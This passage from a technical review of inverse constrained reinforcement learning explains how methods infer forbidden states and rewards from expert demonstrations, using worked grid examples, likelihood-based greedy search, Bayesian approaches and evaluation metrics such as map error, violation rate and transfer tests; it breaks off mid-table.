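A limit adds further ambiguity, which *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes exactly. One of its examples has a single state and two actions. The first action earns 0 and the second earns 2, so a noisy expert at a temperature of 1 would choose the second 88% of the time. A limit caps this at 75%, so the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. Any reward above 1.10 for the second action would give the same result, because without the cap the expert would choose it more than 75% of the time. A method that ignores the cap infers a reward of 1.10, the value at which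 an unconstrained expert would choose the second action 75% of the time. The error has no effect on the imitator's behaviour while the cap exists, but without the cap the expert would move to 88% and the imitator would stay at 75%.

They prove in general that when an expert is exactly at a limit, any non-negative multiple of that limit's cost can be added to the reward without changing the expert's behaviour. They also prove that, for noisy experts of this kind, an inferred reward works under slightly different transition rules and arbitrary new limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

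Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 tiles. An agent reaches the tile it aims for 90% of the time and otherwise lands on a random neighbouring tile. Two tiles carry a reward of 0.5, and the expert may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The agent can enter these areas, unlike the water in Shah and colleagues' grid. The experiment compared two methods, one that included the limits and one that left them out. Both received the expert's exact average behaviour, which removes sampling error. Each ran once with a reward feature for each of the 20 boundary tiles and once with a feature for each of the 36 tiles.

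They then measured how far each learned policy fell short of the best policy on an objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.

| Method | Reward features | Shortfall with the limits in place | Shortfall after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits | 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knows the limits | 36 | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
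| Ignores the limits | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the risk of judging a method by its predictions. With a feature for every tile, the method that ignored the limits could imitate them by giving the restricted tiles lower rewards. This made it ten times more accurate than the 20-feature version while the limits were in place, but about twice as bad once they were removed.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a condition that guarantees the reward can be recovered exactly when the limits are known. Roughly, no combination of reward features can equal a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. The 20 boundary features satisfy this condition, but the 36 features do not. Shah and colleagues' terrain features fail it by design, because "this tile is water" is both a reward feature and the exact description of the constraint.

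Different constraints can also explain the same behaviour. On the six-path grid, a method could infer a ban on the centre tile, on all water, or on the two moves that lead into the centre. Each ban removes the same four paths, so all three fit the data equally well, but they would differ on a map with a second water tile. The usual preference for the smallest set of constraints, which *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also describes, favours the simplest explanation, which may be wrong.

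### Why a penalty cannot always replace a limit

Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions against inferring only a reward and using large penalties in place of limits. That approach is appealing because rewards and limits are so hard to tell apart.

An inferred reward can permit unsafe behaviour even when it explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. One proof uses a single state and two actions, with a rule that the agent may take each action at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose each action with probability one half. For that policy to be optimal without the rule, both actions must have the same reward, since otherwise the agent would do better by always taking the more rewarding one. But then always taking the first action is also optimal, and it breaks the rule. A decision problem without limits always has an optimal policy with no randomness, so an inferred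 reward alone cannot enforce the randomness that some limits require.

Under this proposition, some optimal policies are unsafe, but an agent might still pick a safe one. A maximum entropy agent with equal rewards would choose each action half the time and obey the rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, for a noisy expert like theirs, some penalty always reproduces the effect of the limits exactly. One example is the weight of −2.46 that matched a 10% budget on the six-path grid.

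The second proposition is that when several experts share a limit, there may be no single penalty that works for all of them, because the right penalty depends on what each expert wants. Lindner and colleagues add a second expert to the same two-action example. The first expert values both actions equally, so the penalty must be the same for each. The second values one action at 0 and the other at 1, so the penalty must be larger by 1 for the better action. No penalty can meet both conditions, even though the method knows both rewards.

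Noise in the experts doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a second grass-lover on the six-path grid has stronger tastes, with weights of +2 for grass and −2 for rock, and the same 10% budget for crossing the centre. It has less reason to leave the grass path, so a penalty of 1.57 is enough to hold it to 10%, while the original grass-lover needs 2.46. If both experts had the smaller penalty, the original one would exceed the budget by crossing in 21% of its runs. If both had the larger penalty, the second would cross in only 4%.

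These proofs concern frequency limits. For a strict prohibition and an agent that always takes the best action, a shared penalty does work if it exceeds anything the agent could gain by crossing the tile. But demonstrations cannot show how large the penalty must be for rewards that nobody has yet offered. In Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments, none of the methods that relied on inferred rewards learned safe policies.

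### Constraints that allow exceptions

Researchers have loosened hard constraints in two main ways, and they call both results soft constraints. Gaurav and colleagues use the term for a limit on the average across runs. In their example, the limit is 3 units of energy. A hard constraint would apply that limit to every run, while a soft constraint allows a run to use 5 units as long as the average stays at or below 3.

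Like most methods in the field, their method takes the reward as given. It starts by guessing the cost of each state and action, then alternates between two steps. First it finds the policy that earns the most reward within the current limit. Then it raises the cost of the policies it has found so far while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. A policy that earns more than the expert by breaking the true constraint ends up over the cost limit, so the search moves to other policies.

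In theory, this procedure recovers the expert's behaviour if only one policy achieves the expert's reward. The practical version replaces a difficult optimisation with a simpler one and loses this guarantee. Gaurav and colleagues tested it on two seven-by-seven grids, measuring the average squared difference between the true and inferred constraint values. Their method's errors were 0.08 and 0.04, against 0.11 and 0.21 for an earlier method designed for hard constraints. On the second grid, however, its agent moved hardly more like the expert than the agent from an imitation method did, even though the imitation method's constraint error was much higher, at 0.25. In further tests on slippery grids, the inferred constraint improved with a little randomness but got worse with too much.

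Glazier and colleagues instead define a soft constraint as a penalty subtracted from a known reward. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses a similar definition, with a penalty for each violation. A constraint of this kind is very close to what the table above calls a dislike. The difference is that any avoidance the known reward does not explain counts as a constraint. If the known reward leaves out a real dislike, the method will report that dislike as a constraint.

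Their grid has nine rows and nine columns, and 92 features: one for each of the 81 tiles, eight for the directions of movement and three for colours. The method fits a penalty to each feature with the usual maximum entropy gradient. To compare penalties across grids, it also converts each one into a number between 0 and 1:

probability of a constraint = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

where σ measures how much the rewards vary in the original and learned models. A penalty of σ gives 50%, and a penalty of 2σ gives 73%. Glazier and colleagues intend the formula to give small values for penalties near zero, but a penalty of exactly zero gives 27%. The output is best understood as a rescaled penalty, since nothing in the formula ensures that 27% of the features with that score are really constraints.

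With every score of at least 0.6 treated as a hard constraint, the method performed about as well as Scobee and Sastry's on their grid, or better. The next tests used random grids with soft constraints, both in deterministic worlds and in worlds where 10% of actions fail. False alarms became less common as the number of demonstrations grew to 100.

However, these tests provide little evidence about rules that experts choose to break. Every constraint had a penalty of 50, while a straight move had a penalty of 4 and the goal gave a reward of 10. An expert would accept 12 extra straight moves to avoid one violation, and a detour on a nine-by-nine grid is seldom that long. Most violations would therefore come from failed actions, because the expert would treat the constraint as hard. A penalty of 5 or 10 would have forced experts to weigh violations against longer routes.

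Glazier and colleagues also moved learned penalties to 50 new random grids, where the method received 50 fresh demonstrations. It learned faster and earned more reward when it started with the old penalties than when it started without them. Penalties attached to colours and directions can carry over because they do not depend on the layout. But the rewards for moving and for reaching the goal stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether a penalty learned under one set of rewards is still the right size under another.

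## Finding forbidden tiles by likelihood

When the reward is known, a method can find forbidden tiles by looking for places experts should have gone but never did. Scobee and Sastry turned this idea into an algorithm that adds one constraint at a time, and Shah and colleagues still use its central step.

The algorithm needs the demonstrations, the nominal model, the reward and a list of candidate constraints, which can be tiles, actions or features. Before looking at the data, the algorithm treats every set of constraints as equally probable, so the most probable set afterwards is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. If no demonstration breaks a constraint in the set C, the likelihood of N demonstrations is

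P(demonstrations | C) = exp(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ

where Z(C) is the partition function summed over the routes that C leaves open. If any demonstration breaks a constraint, the likelihood is zero.

The total reward is the same for every C, so only Z(C) matters. As Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, explain, the most likely set is the one with the smallest Z among those that no demonstration breaks. They also show that a new constraint changes Z in a simple way:

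new Z = old Z × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that an expert would break the new constraint if it did not apply. Adding the constraint therefore raises the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p) nats per demonstration. The best candidate is the constraint with the highest p under the current model, among those that no demonstration breaks.

To find p, the algorithm has to count the runs that touch a tile, not the visits to it. An expert that stands on a tile for three steps visits it three times, but forbidding the tile removes only one run. Scobee and Sastry therefore track the share of runs that have touched each candidate tile at least once by each time step. A single pass through the time steps gives p for every candidate.

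The search then works as follows.

1. Calculate how a noisy expert would behave under the constraints found so far, and find p for each candidate.
2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. Take the remaining candidate with the largest p. If its gain is at or below a chosen threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise add it to the set of constraints and return to the first step.

### What the greedy bound guarantees

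This search is greedy: it adds the best single constraint at each step and never removes one. Checking every combination would take too long, since there are nearly two trillion ways to choose ten tiles from a nine-by-nine grid. The task is a maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to pick a fixed number of sets that cover as much total weight as possible. Here, each set contains the routes that break one constraint, and a route's weight is its probability under the nominal model.

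Scobee and Sastry use a known result about that problem to show that after k rounds

probability removed by the greedy set ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) × probability removed by the best set of k constraints

If the greedy set falls short of the best set, adding all k constraints from the best set would make up the shortfall, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of it. The greedy search picks a constraint at least as good as that one, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall. The greedy set is therefore guaranteed to reach 100% of the best set's value for one constraint, 75% for two, and never less than about 63%.

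The bound is a weaker guarantee of fit than it appears. If the best large set removed 99% of the probability, the log-likelihood would rise by 4.6 nats per demonstration. A greedy set that removed only 63% as much would raise it by just under 1 nat. More importantly, the bound doesn't guarantee that the constraints are correct, since even the set that removes the most probability may include tiles that experts are free to enter.

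### Forbidding an unvisited tile never lowers the likelihood

With the reward fixed, the log-likelihood is

log P = total reward of the demonstrations − N log Z(C)

Suppose the method forbids another tile that no demonstration visits. The first term stays the same, because every demonstration remains possible. Z loses exp(reward), which is always positive, for each open route through the tile. Z therefore shrinks, or stays the same if there are no such routes. As a result, the log-likelihood rises or stays the same, even if the tile is actually permitted.

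Refitting the reward weights afterwards does not change this. The old weights already fit at least as well as before, and the best new weights must fit at least as well as the old ones. Methods that infer the reward and the constraints together therefore have the same problem.

Without further restriction, forbidding everything that the demonstrations do not contain maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry call this the trivial solution. If the candidate constraints include every combination of state and action, it forbids even moves that the experts never made from tiles they visited. An agent that obeyed it could only recombine steps that the experts had already taken.

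The paper describes three ways to avoid this. A designer can restrict the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, subtract a penalty for each constraint added, or stop the greedy search once the gains become small. The paper uses the third, because the penalty would still require comparing an enormous number of combinations of constraints.

How well a restricted library works depends on which candidates it contains. Stocking and colleagues also recommend candidates of roughly equal size, since more routes pass through a larger region and forbidding it can explain away more of an expert's odd behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's candidates don't follow this advice, since a single tile competes with actions that an expert could take anywhere and with features that may cover many tiles.

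### The grass-lover alone

In the six-path grid, the search can find a true constraint and then infer a false one. Suppose all the demonstrations come from the grass-lover and take the grass path. The method is given the grass-lover's weights, +1 for grass and −1 for rock.

With every tile open,

Z = e¹ + e⁻¹ + 4 ≈ 7.09

where the 4 comes from the four routes through the centre. The demonstrations visit five tiles, which leaves four candidates.

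| Candidate tile | Routes through it | Share of expected runs | Gain in the first round | Gain once the centre is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centre (water)** | 4 | 56% | 0.83 | |
| **Middle left** | 3 | 33% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| **Bottom middle** | 3 | 33% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| **Rock corner** | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

In the first round, forbidding the centre tile raises the log-likelihood the most. It reduces Z from 7.09 to 3.09, a gain of ln(7.09 / 3.09) ≈ 0.83 nats per demonstration.

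Only the grass path and the rock path remain, and the other three candidates all lie on the rock path. Forbidding any one of them closes that path, reduces Z to 2.72 and gains another 0.13 nats. With a threshold of 0.1, the method wrongly forbids one of these tiles. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly stops after forbidding the centre.

The data don't distinguish between the three tied tiles, so which one is forbidden depends on how the program breaks ties. Once that tile is forbidden, the model gives the grass path a probability of 100% and matches the demonstrations perfectly. Forbidding either of the other two would not raise the likelihood, so the search stops at any threshold of zero or above.

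The rock corner's gain was 0.05 in the first round, below a threshold of 0.1. It rose to 0.13 after the centre was removed, because fewer routes remained and the model assigned the rock path a larger share of the probability. Adding a true constraint can therefore push a permitted tile's gain over the threshold.

A library of terrain types would not prevent the error. The candidates would be "no water" and "no rock", since the demonstrations cross grass and normal ground. "No rock" gains the same 0.13 nats and would do more damage on another map, because it would forbid every rock tile there.

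### What the threshold measures

With a threshold of d, the method accepts an unvisited tile as forbidden only if the model predicts that more than 1 − e⁻ᵈ of runs would cross it. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 10% of runs, and one of 0.5 to about 39%. Shah and colleagues describe setting the threshold as arguably the most critical step in their method, and quote a useful range from 0.01 to 2, which corresponds to about 1% to 86% of runs.

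A test on a five-by-five grid compared four thresholds across that range, and 2 consistently produced the lowest rate of invented constraints. The formula predicts this, but it doesn't make 2 a good choice, because a high threshold also rejects real constraints. On the six-path grid, a threshold of 2 would miss the water, because the threshold there must lie between 0.13 and 0.83. A user who did not already know the answer could not work out that range from the demonstrations.

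Scobee and Sastry base their stopping rule on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over routes is from the distribution in the demonstrations. They chose it because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the likelihood of a whole data set shrinks as the set grows, even if each run is as probable as before. Adding a constraint reduces the divergence by exactly the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration.

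Using the gain per demonstration lets one threshold work for data sets of different sizes, but it discards information about how strong the evidence is. If the rock path is open, the grass-lover takes it in 12% of runs. There is then a 28% chance that all of 10 runs follow the grass path, so 10 such runs are only weak evidence that the rock path is closed. The chance falls to about three in a million for 100 runs, which would be very strong evidence. The gain per demonstration is 0.13 in both cases, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the constraint even after 100 runs.

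A threshold on the total gain would distinguish the two cases. The total is 1.3 nats for ten runs and 12.7 for a hundred, so a threshold of 3 nats would reject the constraint with ten runs and accept it with a hundred. However, with enough data it would also accept constraints that barely affect behaviour.

The number of demonstrations still matters under the original rule because it affects which tiles become candidates. If a permitted tile would gain g nats under an otherwise correct model, the probability that N runs all miss it is e⁻ᵍᴺ. For a tile whose gain equals a threshold of 0.1, this probability is 37% with ten runs and about 1 in 22,000 with a hundred. At a threshold of 0.01, it is 37% even with a hundred runs.

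### The nine-by-nine grid

In the main example on their nine-by-nine grid, Scobee and Sastry gave the search 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1. The method selected a feature constraint, an action constraint and state constraints, and all of them matched real constraints.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, and measured the share of selected constraints that were not real. This error rate rose as the threshold fell, because the search went on to accept constraints that barely improved the fit. More demonstrations reduced the error rate and brought the model's predictions closer to the experts' behaviour.

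The exception was with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, where the model sometimes matched its data extremely well even though a large share of its constraints were false. In the grass-lover example, too, the model fit the data perfectly but included a constraint that didn't exist. A researcher who judged the result only by its fit to the demonstrations would choose the wrong threshold. Scobee and Sastry chose 0.1 as a good balance and also used it in their experiment with human walkers.

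The threshold also explains why the method missed the real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Suppose one run in a thousand would include that move if it were allowed. Forbidding it would then gain 0.001 nats, far below the threshold, and there would be about a 90% chance that none of 100 demonstrations included it. Missing the ban has no effect on this task, but an agent that used the inferred constraints to travel from right to left could break the rule repeatedly.

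McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the search to worlds where moves can fail. They forbid an action if its chance of leading to a forbidden tile exceeds a set risk level. In their grid test, they gave the method 100 demonstrations and set the risk level at 25%. Each move had a 10% chance of going in a different, random direction.

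The first three constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was real, but the sixth was false. It lay on the boundary of the area the demonstrations covered, while real constraints outside that area remained undiscovered. The threshold is hard to set by eye, because a user who stopped where the gains fell would have missed the fifth constraint.

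### A neural network instead of a list

The greedy search needs a finite list of candidates and a model of how the world works. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network. For each state and action, the network outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The value for a whole run is the product of the values at each step.

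Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn the known reward while avoiding whatever the network currently marks as forbidden. The network then changes in the direction

average gradient of log ζ over the demonstrations − average gradient of log ζ over the agent's runs

This raises ζ for what experts do and lowers it for what only the agent does. If the agent keeps crossing a tile that experts avoid, the network gradually marks it as forbidden. The method uses the agent's own runs in place of the sum over all routes, so it can work in a simulator without knowing the simulator's transition rule.

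The greedy search treats every unvisited tile as a candidate and calculates the effect of forbidding it. In the neural version, a tile that neither the experts nor the agent visits contributes nothing to the gradient, so its value depends on the network's initial weights and on what the network learned about similar states. A forbidden tile in an unexplored corner may appear permitted, or a permitted one forbidden, only because it resembles a tile elsewhere.

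The neural version of the problem still has the trivial solution of forbidding every state outside the demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. Anwar and colleagues discourage this solution with an extra term that pushes ζ towards 1 on both the demonstrations and the agent's runs. Someone still has to choose the weight on this term, which plays much the same role as the threshold. According to the survey, training also slows when the agent and the experts visit the same states, because one part of the gradient pushes towards marking them as forbidden and the other towards marking them as permitted. This conflict can also cause the method to misclassify safe states.

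In one test, Anwar and colleagues used a grid with a rectangular track, where an agent earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a golden tile. Without constraints, the agent stepped back and forth on one of these tiles. With constraints learned from an expert that drove round the track, it earned as much reward as the expert. The method also worked for two simulated robots that were not allowed to move too far backwards.

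They then transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a point-shaped robot and to a copy of the first robot with two disabled legs. Agents that used these constraints performed as well as an expert. Two other methods were tested for comparison: a plain classifier trained to separate expert runs from those of an unconstrained agent, and an adapted imitation method. Their agents broke no constraints but earned less reward than an agent that ignored them, probably because both methods had forbidden too much. The imitation method had matched the expert on the original robot, so its excess constraints only became apparent in the transfer test.

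### Degrees of belief

Bayesian methods give each constraint a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) start with a prior, the probability of each constraint set before any demonstrations, and update it using the likelihood. Even a ten-by-ten grid has about 10³⁰ possible sets of forbidden tiles, too many to check them all. The method therefore samples constraint sets, together with a penalty for breaking them, sampling more often those that make the demonstrations more likely.

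If constraints are absolute, the six-path grid is small enough to calculate exactly how likely each tile is to be forbidden. Suppose each tile has a prior probability of 50% of being forbidden, and the grass-lover takes the grass path ten times. The five visited tiles must be permitted. The centre has a 98.6% probability of being forbidden, and the other three unvisited tiles have about 55% each. The greedy search at a threshold of 0.1 would forbid the centre and one of those three tiles, without indicating that the evidence against the centre is much stronger.

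The prior matters most where there is least evidence. Lowering it from 50% to 10% for each tile barely changes the centre's final probability, which becomes 98%, but reduces the other three to between 21% and 22%. More runs along the same path would not settle which of those three tiles are forbidden. With the 50% prior, each one approaches 57% as the number of runs grows, because the runs are evidence only that at least one of them blocks the rock path.

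Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to decide which demonstrations to request next and to plan routes that stay safe if the best guess is wrong. On this grid, the obvious request is a run by a rock-lover, since one trip along the rock path would show that all three tiles are permitted. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* instead uses a person's rankings of groups of demonstrations. These demonstrations may break constraints to different degrees, so the method can learn about some forbidden tiles from runs that enter them. It also avoids computing a new policy for each constraint set it considers.

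Sampling whole constraint sets is difficult outside small, discrete worlds. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues describe earlier Bayesian methods as limited to discrete states or toy environments such as grids. Their survey explains how a neural network can instead estimate how permissible each action is by outputting a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. A wider curve means a less certain estimate.

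*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how cautious to be by setting a confidence level, such as 90%. The method aims to return a constraint that has that probability of being at least as strict as the true one. To do this, it uses a low percentile of the Beta distribution instead of the average.

As a simplified example, suppose the method begins with a flat curve and counts each comparable expert run as one piece of evidence that a route is safe. At 90% confidence, the route's safety score is 0.10 with no comparable runs, 0.79 with nine and 0.98 with ninety-nine. In the real method, a neural network determines how much each run counts.

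Unfamiliar routes are therefore effectively forbidden at first and become permitted as evidence accumulates. The greedy search instead leaves an unvisited tile open unless forbidding it improves the fit enough. Forbidding unfamiliar routes by default would have kept an agent from breaking the diagonal rule that was missed on the nine-by-nine grid, but it would also keep the agent off permitted tiles that no expert had a reason to visit. To show when this caution reduces reward too much, Subramanian and colleagues train an agent under the inferred constraint and compare its reward with a target set by the user. If the reward is too low, the method flags a need for more demonstrations.

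## What it means to recover the right answer

A designer who knows the true map can score an inferred map in several ways, and these can rank two methods differently. Some scores compare the inferred tiles with the true ones. Others measure what an agent does when it acts on the inferred limits.

### Comparing the maps

Gaurav and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the true and inferred maps, which they call the constraint mean squared error. If both maps contain only 0 for a permitted tile and 1 for a forbidden one, each wrong tile adds 1 to the sum and each correct tile adds 0, so the average is the share of tiles that the method gets wrong.

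On the six-path grid, suppose one method produces an empty map, which forbids nothing, and another produces an overcautious map, which forbids the centre and the rock corner. Each map is wrong about one of the nine tiles, so both have an error of 1/9, or about 0.11. But an agent that used the empty map could walk into the water at the centre, while the overcautious map blocks the only path that suits the rock-lover.

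The squared error can also be lower for a map that doesn't single out any tile. A neural network that gave every tile a value of 1/9 would have an error of 8/81, or about 0.10, which is slightly better than both maps. An error is easier to interpret next to the error of an empty map, which equals the share of forbidden tiles. On a grid where 5% of tiles are forbidden, a method with an error of 0.05 has done no better than an empty map.

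Precision and recall separate the two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of declared constraints that are real, and recall is the share of real constraints that are declared. The overcautious map has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. The empty map has a recall of 0, and its precision is undefined because it contains no declared constraints. Some papers combine the two measures into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 2/3 for the overcautious map.

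Papers also report a "false positive rate", but they use the term in two senses. Scobee and Sastry divide the number of invented constraints by the number of constraints declared, which gives one minus the precision. Statisticians usually divide by the number of permitted tiles instead. Shah and colleagues appear to use the statistical definition, since they report a rate of about 2% alongside a precision of 87%.

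The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a ten-by-ten grid has 10 forbidden tiles, and a method declares 20 tiles forbidden, including all the real ones. Half of its declared constraints are false, but it has wrongly marked only 10 of the 90 permitted tiles, or 11%, as forbidden. Neither rate counts the constraints a method misses, so a method can keep both low by declaring only its most certain constraint.

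Soft constraints have to be counted differently, because a method can find a real constraint and still misjudge its strength. Glazier and colleagues count a constraint as a false positive only if the true grid has no such constraint and the inferred probability exceeds the true one by more than a set tolerance, so overestimating a real constraint's strength does not count.

### Letting an agent act on the map

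The designer can also train an agent to earn the known reward within the inferred limits, then check its runs against the true limits. Liu and colleagues use two scores for this. The violation rate is the probability that a run breaks a true limit. The feasible cumulative reward is the reward that the agent collects before it breaks any.

The table shows these scores for the two maps. The agents are noisy, like the scripted experts, and follow the maximum entropy model at a temperature of 1.

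| | True map | Empty map | Overcautious map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map error** | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Recall** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Invented share of declared constraints** | 0% | undefined | 50% |
| **Invented share of permitted tiles** | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| **Violation rate, either agent** | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| **Reward before a violation, grass-lover** | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| **Reward before a violation, rock-lover** | 0.76 | 0.33 | −1.00 |

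The grass-lover earns more with the overcautious map than with the true one, because the invented constraint blocks a path the grass-lover would take only by mistake. In a test that used only grass-lovers, this map would have a perfect violation rate and a higher reward than the true map, and the test would miss the damage, which appears only when the rock-lover uses the map.

The 56% violation rate for the empty map also depends on the noise. An agent that always takes the best action goes straight to its favourite corner and never enters the water, even if it believes the water is open. A violation rate is informative only if an agent that ignored the limits would break them. Liu and colleagues checked this in their simulated robot tasks by training agents that did not know the limits, and they chose limits those agents tended to break.

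Results also depend on how a paper treats runs with violations. Liu and colleagues define feasible reward as the reward collected before a violation, but their figure captions describe it as the reward from runs without a violation. If the average leaves out every run that enters the water, the grass-lover with the empty map earns 0.76, the same as with the true map.

A method can achieve a low violation rate by being too cautious, so its reward needs to be reported too. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a simulated walking robot, a method adapted from imitation learning never broke the limit but had a reward of only 28. The maximum entropy method broke it in 19% of runs and had a reward of 127. Choosing between them depends on how much harm a violation does, which neither the violation rate nor the reward measures.

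Runs of different lengths are also hard to compare. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking a limit at each step would break it in about 10% of ten-step runs and about 40% of fifty-step runs. Outside small grids, a poor score may also result from poor training, since an agent can fail to obey a correctly inferred limit. On a small grid, a program can compute the agent's policy exactly, which rules out this explanation.

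### Good behaviour from a wrong map

Liu and colleagues tested four methods on a seven-by-seven grid with four layouts of forbidden tiles. The methods were a classifier that separates expert runs from the agent's own, the adapted imitation method, a neural version of the maximum entropy method, and a Bayesian version that gives each action a Beta distribution.

Every method except the imitation method learned a policy that closely matched the expert's. But the inferred constraint maps differed considerably from the true ones, and in most settings they included too many constraints. The maximum entropy and Bayesian methods both had a term that discourages large sets of constraints, but it had little effect. Liu and colleagues present the maps for visual comparison, which shows the direction of the error better than its size.

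Gaurav and colleagues' results also show that map error is a poor guide to behaviour. They measured the difference between the agent's and the expert's distributions of visits and actions, so a lower score means a closer match. On one of their grids, the neural method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had a slightly lower map error than an imitation method. But its agent behaved less like the expert, scoring 2.15 against the imitation method's 1.29, although the neural method's score varied widely across the five repetitions.

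The inferred map can also leave out forbidden tiles. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) tested six exploration strategies on four seven-by-seven grids. The agent could move in eight directions, and each action had a 5% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. The reward and the total cost of violations gradually approached the expert's on all four grids, but on two of them the strategies found only some of the forbidden tiles.

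Yue and colleagues explain that entering the remaining tiles would not have earned the agent any more reward, so they did not affect the expert's best behaviour. Their theory sorts actions by comparing them with what the expert does, given a known reward:

- If the expert takes an action, the method treats it as permitted.
- If the expert avoids an action that would have earned more, the method infers a constraint.
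- If the expert avoids an action that would not have earned more, the method adds no constraint, because none is needed to explain the choice.

Their agent also had more information than a fixed set of runs provides, because it explored the grid itself and could observe the expert's choice in every state it visited. This probably helps explain why, unlike the methods in Liu and colleagues' test, it did not forbid large unvisited areas.

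Yue and colleagues start from intersection over union, which divides the number of tiles forbidden on both the inferred and true maps by the number forbidden on at least one. The overcautious map scores 1/2. The empty map scores 0, as does any other map that misses every real constraint, however many tiles it wrongly forbids. Their weighted version therefore gives negative scores to maps with no overlap. When applied tile by tile, it still gives the overcautious map 1/2 but gives the empty map −0.63.

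That penalty fits poorly with their own theory. A grass-lover who always takes the best action earns 1 on the grass path and would earn 0 on any path through the centre. This expert would stay off the centre even if it were open, so under the theory there is no constraint to infer there. The empty map is therefore the right answer under the theory, but it scores poorly against the true map. A noisy grass-lover would cross an open centre in 56% of runs, so leaving out the constraint in that case would be a real failure.

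### What exact recovery can measure

Exact recovery is a poor target for a test with a single task. Part of the score depends on whether the designer put forbidden water where it affects the experts' routes, and a method can only guess where the other water is. Forbidding every tile the experts never visit guarantees perfect recall if they never break a rule, but there may be no evidence for some of those constraints.

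Yue and colleagues propose recovering the whole set of constraints that could explain the expert's behaviour, instead of a single map. They require every constraint in the true set to have a close match in the inferred set, which stops a method from discarding the true constraint. They also require every inferred constraint to have a close match in the true set, which stops a method from succeeding by including everything.

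A designer who wants a simpler score can open each forbidden region in turn and recompute the expert's policy. If the policy stays the same, the demonstrations contain no evidence about that region, and the designer should leave it out of recall or report it separately. The whole region has to be opened at once, because if only one tile is opened, another forbidden tile behind it may still block the way. Scobee and Sastry found a related case in their recordings of people walking round an obstacle. Their method marked only some of the obstacle's tiles, but these already made visits to the others unlikely.

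A constraint that has no effect in one task can still matter in another, so the behaviour scores cannot fully replace the map scores. A close match with the expert shows that the inferred limits are good enough for the demonstrated task, but missed or wrongly inferred constraints can go undetected until the task changes.

A transfer test checks for these mistakes by applying the inferred limits to a different goal, reward or layout. On the six-path grid, suppose a third agent dislikes both grass and rock, with a weight of −1 for each. With the empty map, it crosses the water in 84% of its runs, or in all of them if it always takes the best action. With the overcautious map, it never crosses the water, and avoiding the rock corner doesn't reduce its reward because the grass path is just as good.

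This agent exposes the missed constraint, but the designer needs the rock-lover to expose the invented one. A useful set of transfer tasks should therefore tempt agents towards forbidden tiles that the original experts had no reason to enter, and require them to use permitted tiles that those experts never used.

*ILCL* (2025), which infers rules about the order and timing of events, tests whether the inferred rules still work in new environments. The experiment used ten new environments for one task and four for each of two others. In each, an agent was trained under the inferred rule and then ran 1,000 times with different starts or goals. A run counted as a violation if the agent broke the true rule at any step. The paper reports violation rates for both the original and new environments.

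### Why reward weights are hard to compare

A method that infers preferences as well as limits can be scored by the distance between the true and learned reward weights. On a terrain grid, this score can be misleading even if the method has found the preferences exactly.

Shah and colleagues assign exactly one terrain to each tile, so adding 1 to all four terrain weights adds 1 to the reward of every tile. As on the first three-by-three grid, this doesn't change the expert's behaviour if all runs have the same length. Subtracting 2 from every weight would likewise leave the grass-lover's behaviour the same, even though all its weights would become negative. An expert's preferences therefore show only in the differences between weights, not in their signs.

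If runs can have different lengths, the added constant acts as a bonus or penalty for each step, so it affects behaviour and the data can help determine it. Shah and colleagues compare the true and learned weights in bar charts and interpret negative values as aversions. That interpretation depends on the length of the runs and on the problem with the water weight described earlier.

Even fewer weights can be recovered on the six-path grid. Once the water is closed, the two remaining paths cross the same amount of normal ground, so demonstrations can reveal only the difference between the grass and rock weights. The table compares several learned rewards with the grass-lover's true reward, counting the start and goal as normal ground. EPIC measures the distance between rewards and is designed to ignore some harmless differences.

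| Grass, rock, normal, water | Runs on the grass path | Straight-line distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, −1, 0, 0 (true)** | 88% | 0 | 0 |
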